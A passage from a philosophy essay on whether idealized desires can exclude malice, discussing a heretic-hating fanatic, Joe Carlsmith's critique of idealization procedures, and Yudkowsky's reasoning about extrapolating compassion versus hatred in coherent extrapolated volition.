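Neutral conditions may not change the fanatic. If he has his facts right and still thinks heretics deserve to suffer, the theorist has to accept that their suffering is good by his standards, much as Street accepts that a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. The best defence of neutral conditions is that a test can correct people only if it can give answers they don't welcome. Many people have been certain of moral views that we now find appalling, and they would have written those views into the ideal. The theorist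 can also accept that the fanatic's wish survives idealization and still oppose it, for example by helping the heretics escape, because she has values of her own.

Moral conditions are supposed to remove the wish, but the familiar ones may not be strong enough.

| What we require of the fanatic | Whether he still wants heretics to suffer |
|---|---|
| Impartiality | Yes, since he would make no exception for his brother or himself |
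| Compassion | Perhaps less strongly, as a compassionate judge may still want a murderer punished |
| No desire for anyone's suffering | No |

Only the last requirement guarantees freedom from malice, and it does so by stipulating it. It would also remove the avenger's wish and the righteous indignation that, according to Sidgwick, common sense approves of. A theorist who thinks some anger is legitimate would have to make exceptions, and she would need a moral view to choose them. The fanatic could write his own ideal, in which the perfect judge is devout and pitiless towards error. To explain why her judge is better than his, the theorist has to say why compassion is better than zeal, and that explanation would provide the moral justification that the ideal was supposed to provide.

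A theorist who writes the removal of malice into the ideal has her best defence in admitting that she starts from goodwill, as Harsanyi did. She can then use this compassionate ideal to work out what goodwill requires in hard cases, such as whether to lie to a dying man. Her argument is circular only if she also claims that the ideal proves cruelty to be wrong.

With truth-tracking conditions, the theorist can say that the fanatic is mistaken, because the heretics' suffering is bad and he would see this under better conditions. This explains why the wish ought to disappear, which neither of the other approaches does. But desire is now only a guide to value and not its source, so the theorist has given up subjectivism. She also has to show that compassion is a reliable guide, since the fanatic will say that zeal is the reliable one. We can check compassion only against other moral judgments,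 and it sometimes misleads us, as when a parent can't bear to let a doctor vaccinate a crying child.

The best argument for this approach is that it treats malicious acts as bad because of what they do to the victim. Most people think burning a heretic is bad for that reason. It seems odd to say that it is bad because the man who lit the fire would object to it if he were better informed or kinder.

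### Joe Carlsmith on choosing a procedure

All three approaches assume that we can say what idealizing a person involves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the Carlsmith of the revenge experiments) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), although he finds the basic idea of idealization attractive. He gives examples of people whom idealization is supposed to correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot that feels nothing. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't have it.

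Joe Carlsmith thinks that of the eight people on his list, only Alfred is making a straightforward mistake about how to get what he wants. Correcting Harriet means siding with one of her desires against the other. He suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they have Alfred in mind and don't notice that cases like Harriet's need something more.

If people's values were written down inside them, like the goal of a robot programmed to make paperclips, we could give someone more knowledge and check that his values hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that human values are too jumbled for this. Idealization is supposed to sort out the jumble, so we can't reject a procedure just because it changes what a person values. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call the effect brainwashing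 before reading the novel and insight afterwards. A novel that turned gentle people into persecutors would raise the same problem. If there is no independent truth about value, it is hard to say whether such a novel brainwashes its readers or gives them insight.

Full information is the obvious candidate for a procedure that is best whatever people value. But Carlsmith objects that it won't settle conflicts between a person's values, and he shares Railton's worry about the order in which she learns things. We could add more conditions, but we would have to choose which. He asks why we should consult people when they are calm and not when they are angry. An avenger might say that she sees her enemy most clearly when she is furious. Carlsmith also asks what counts as a bias if there is no truth for it to distort.

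Another possibility is to choose the idealization procedure according to each person's present attitudes. That seems to help Harriet, who wants to lose her sadistic desire, but Carlsmith asks why her second-order desire should take priority over the sadistic one. This method also provides no check on those attitudes. A fanatic might choose a procedure in which he prays daily and never reads a heretical book, and if his choice settles the matter, we can't say that he chose badly.

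We may want to say that a malicious man wouldn't choose to keep his malice if he were wiser. Then we need to say what makes him wiser, and it would be circular to answer that it is whatever he would choose if he were wiser. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. We could look instead for a procedure that people would approve of after going through it, but far too many procedures would pass. Someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, and a fanatic would probably be grateful for his fifty years of prayer.

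Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies approve every step. Carlsmith always wants to ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or another set to check the checkers. Each extra check might catch a mistake, so any stopping point seems arbitrary.

He considers the hope that most reasonable idealization procedures would roughly agree. For example, it seems unlikely that many of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible. But this gives the heretics little comfort about malice, because people have always hated each other and have rarely cared about eating bricks.

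### Whether choosing a procedure is a moral choice

When different procedures would give different results for the fanatic, and we can foresee the difference, choosing a procedure means choosing whether his wish to hurt the heretics will count. That is a moral choice even if the procedure contains no moral words. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his own proposal when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

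Choosing the idealizing conditions on moral grounds doesn't always rig the result. A legislature that bans confessions obtained by torture makes a moral choice that will affect who goes to prison, but it doesn't know who the defendants will be. A theorist can likewise choose full information because she thinks people shouldn't act on falsehoods, and then accept the result. She would be rigging it if she kept changing the conditions until the fanatic became merciful.

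Carlsmith thinks that imaginary selves have authority over a person only if she gives it to them, so people have to decide for themselves what to value. Harriet can side with the kinder woman she might become, but the fanatic can also side with the version of himself who never wavers. On Carlsmith's view, the fanatic's choice is a mistake only if it conflicts with something else he cares about.

### Compassion without hatred

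Yudkowsky faced the same choice as a designer. He considered biasing the procedure towards positive emotions, so that an AI would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. This would be a moral condition, and he objected by asking, "whence came your decision that compassion was positive, and hate wasn't?" The designer made that judgment with a human mind, and extrapolated volition already includes such judgments because it includes people's wish to be better than they are. Yudkowsky therefore preferred to extrapolate the ability to judge emotions rather than guess which emotions deserve to stay.

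He gave the same answer to people who think most of humanity is rotten. They must be comparing humanity with something nicer, and the idea of something nicer came from a human. If some moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded person would accept it, extrapolation should find it too, without the programmers' help. He doubted such an argument existed but said he had planned for the possibility.

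His practical reasons for leaving the procedure alone are good. Extra rules make it more complicated and more likely to go wrong, and they might remove something that made more sense than the designer realized. Hatred is a plausible example. Many people who fought slavery hated it, and some surely hated slave traders. A designer who deleted all hatred might weaken people's opposition to cruelty as well as their taste for it.

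The philosophical answer is weaker. People produced both the judgment that compassion is better than hatred and the fanatic's judgment that pity for heretics is a weakness. When the AI extrapolates the fanatic's wish to be a better person, it extrapolates a wish to pity heretics less. Yudkowsky calls the people we wish we were "humane", which fits the designer's wish much better than the fanatic's. But the human origin of both judgments doesn't show which is right, or which would prevail if the AI extrapolated everyone.

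A designer who trusts her own judgment about compassion could therefore ask why she should put it to billions of people, some of whom reject it. Yudkowsky gives the same reply he gave about built-in rights, that overriding people would be taking over the world. This argument concerns who is entitled to decide, and it holds even if she is right about compassion. But he doesn't think she must help with whatever humanity decides. He says there are things he would decline to help people get even if their extrapolated volitions agreed on them, and that it would be proper for an AI following CEV to decline as well. If the programmers rejected the first result and used another try to add a push towards altruism, they would be the ones deciding that altruism was better.
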